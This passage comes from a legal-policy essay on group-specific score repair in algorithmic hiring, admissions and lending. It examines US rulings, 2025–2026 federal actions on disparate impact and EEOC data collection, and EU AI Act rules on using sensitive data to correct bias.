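Zehlike and colleagues wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the 2023 ruling in which the Supreme Court held race-conscious admissions at two universities unconstitutional (HR Dive, 2026). Their account of US law relied on an earlier case in which the court had accepted race as one factor in a holistic review of each applicant. The universities that lost in 2023 also used holistic review, so adding human review to score repair does not solve the problem in American admissions, although it might in Europe.

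Several of the court's reasons apply to repair. It said that admissions are zero-sum, so helping some applicants because of their race disadvantages others because of theirs. It also criticised the universities' racial categories as imprecise, partly because they treated South Asian and East Asian applicants as one group. Using more detailed intersectional groups might address that criticism, but it would also classify more people by race. Applicants may still describe how race has affected their lives, and a college may consider what this reveals about them as individuals, but a group's θ applies to all its members alike.

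The ruling did not concern sex. A separate law, Title IX, forbids sex discrimination in admissions to public undergraduate colleges and to graduate and professional schools, but it exempts admissions to private undergraduate colleges. Those private colleges therefore have more freedom to adjust scores by sex than by race, though a θ for Black women would still use race. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, so it would be risky for American banks to copy the lender in the original proposal's example of intersectional repair.

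### Federal action on disparate impact since 2025

Federal pressure to reduce disparities has also weakened. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact as a form of employment discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

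On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets them. In its view, an employer should be liable only when a disparity strongly suggests intentional discrimination. The Justice Department said that the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race.

The opinion does not bind courts or Congress. It does not amend Title VII or end private lawsuits or state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stops checking for disparities because federal enforcement has declined could still lose a private case.

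The 80 percent rule may lose its official status. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the opinion criticises by name. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring has gone to the White House for review. If the withdrawal includes the rule, choosing θ to reach the 80 percent ratio will have less legal value, though courts could still use the ratio as evidence.

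### Auditing scores by group

An audit is the easiest of the three uses to defend because it compares groups without changing anyone's score. For example, calculating the acceptance rate of Native American women doesn't cause anyone to lose a place. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit for certain hiring tools.

Critics reply that measuring disparities encourages employers to remove them by favouring some groups. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. New York City took its audit categories from the form used for these reports. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the EEOC considers the data unnecessary for enforcement and thinks collecting them may promote discrimination. Morenoff (2026), in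 *Title VII’s Classification Bar*, describes how litigants have used the reports to argue that neutral policies harm particular groups. This use worries critics and is why supporters want to keep the reports.

Auditors can treat groups unequally by examining some more closely than others. The best argument for doing so is that they must sample a larger share of a small group to get an estimate as precise as a large group's. The best argument against it is that auditors who look only where they expect disadvantage will miss it elsewhere. US law also protects majority groups, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously held that Title VII sets the same standard of evidence for majority and minority plaintiffs, as Sullivan & Cromwell explain. Auditors can address both concerns by collecting extra data on small groups and testing every group against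 the same standard.

In Europe, the main obstacle is often access to data. EU data protection law treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may use only under strict conditions. Sex and age are not special categories, so an audit by sex and age is legally simpler than one by sex and ethnicity.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit-scoring and hiring systems. They may use special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep them from third parties and delete them once the bias has been corrected.

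In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems built by others. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 and postponed the main duties for credit-scoring and hiring systems to December 2027. The original exception did not cover a bank that buys its scores from another company, so whether such a bank is covered now depends on the final wording of the amendment.

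### Repair while designing a model

A developer can also repair the scores in the training data and train a model on them, without giving the model anyone's race or sex. Everyone with the same application then receives the same score. Hacker and colleagues consider this easier to justify than re-ranking, citing *Badeck* in Europe and *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) in the United States.

In *Ricci*, New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, but said that employers may consider how to design a fair test before anyone takes it. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a county had chosen which sections of a police exam to count, partly to reduce racial disparities. An appeals court allowed this because the county scored all candidates the same way.

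The weakness of this approach is that the model cannot direct extra repair to the intended group. Suppose that the training data give Black men θ = 0.9 and everyone else 0. Each Black man's training score rises by 12.6 points. If the raw scores depend only on the applications, a model that minimises squared error learns to add

12.6 × (share of people with the same application details who are Black men).

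A white man gains 7.6 points if 60% of the applicants with matching details are Black men, while a Black man gains only 1.3 if that share is 10%. If the application contains no information about race or sex, everyone gains the same amount and the ranking does not change.

Unequal θ values can still be useful at this stage if the training scores are more biased for some groups, because the model would otherwise learn the bias. But Hacker and colleagues warn that changes made before or during training can overshoot, whereas repairing the final scores gives a precisely defined result. Nachbar also considers altering a decision process to balance its outcomes "extremely problematic" under current law.

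Nachbar's solution is to separate rejecting a poor model from adopting a new one, because the law applies differently to the two steps. A company might abandon a model after an audit reveals a large disparity, then choose a replacement for its accuracy and relevance to the job. This gives developers considerable freedom, but it does not clearly protect a developer who sets θ to 0.9 for one racial group in the training data.

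### Changing live applicants' scores

The strongest argument for repairing live scores unequally is that using scores known to be biased is itself unfair. In the earlier example of a 12.6-point bias against Black men alone, uniform repair undercorrected their scores and distorted everyone else's. A separate θ limits the correction to the people for whom there is evidence of bias. Hacker and colleagues argue that EU law must generally let a decision maker modify scores that would cause unjustified discrimination, because limits on positive action would otherwise force the decision maker to discriminate.

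The argument against group-specific parameters is that an average bias may not describe the person being scored. Measurement bias may have lowered one Black man's score by 25 points and another's by none, yet both have 12.6 points added. A white man with the same raw score as the second then ends up with a lower score than him, although the test did not favor either of them. This objection also applies to uniform repair, but a higher θ for one group makes the effect larger.

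European data law is another obstacle to live repair, which needs the ethnicity of every new applicant. This fits poorly with an exception that requires developers to delete such data once the bias has been corrected, as they can after an audit or after training. EU law also generally forbids basing fully automated decisions with serious effects on special-category data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

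In American hiring, section 703(l) prohibits live repair by race or sex, whether or not the degrees are equal. In Europe, a decision maker using different degrees would need a measurement of bias for each group, a lawful source of data and a reviewer who can override the formula. Someone with such good evidence of bias could often correct the test itself, which would help the people it mismeasured without adjusting anyone's score by race or sex.
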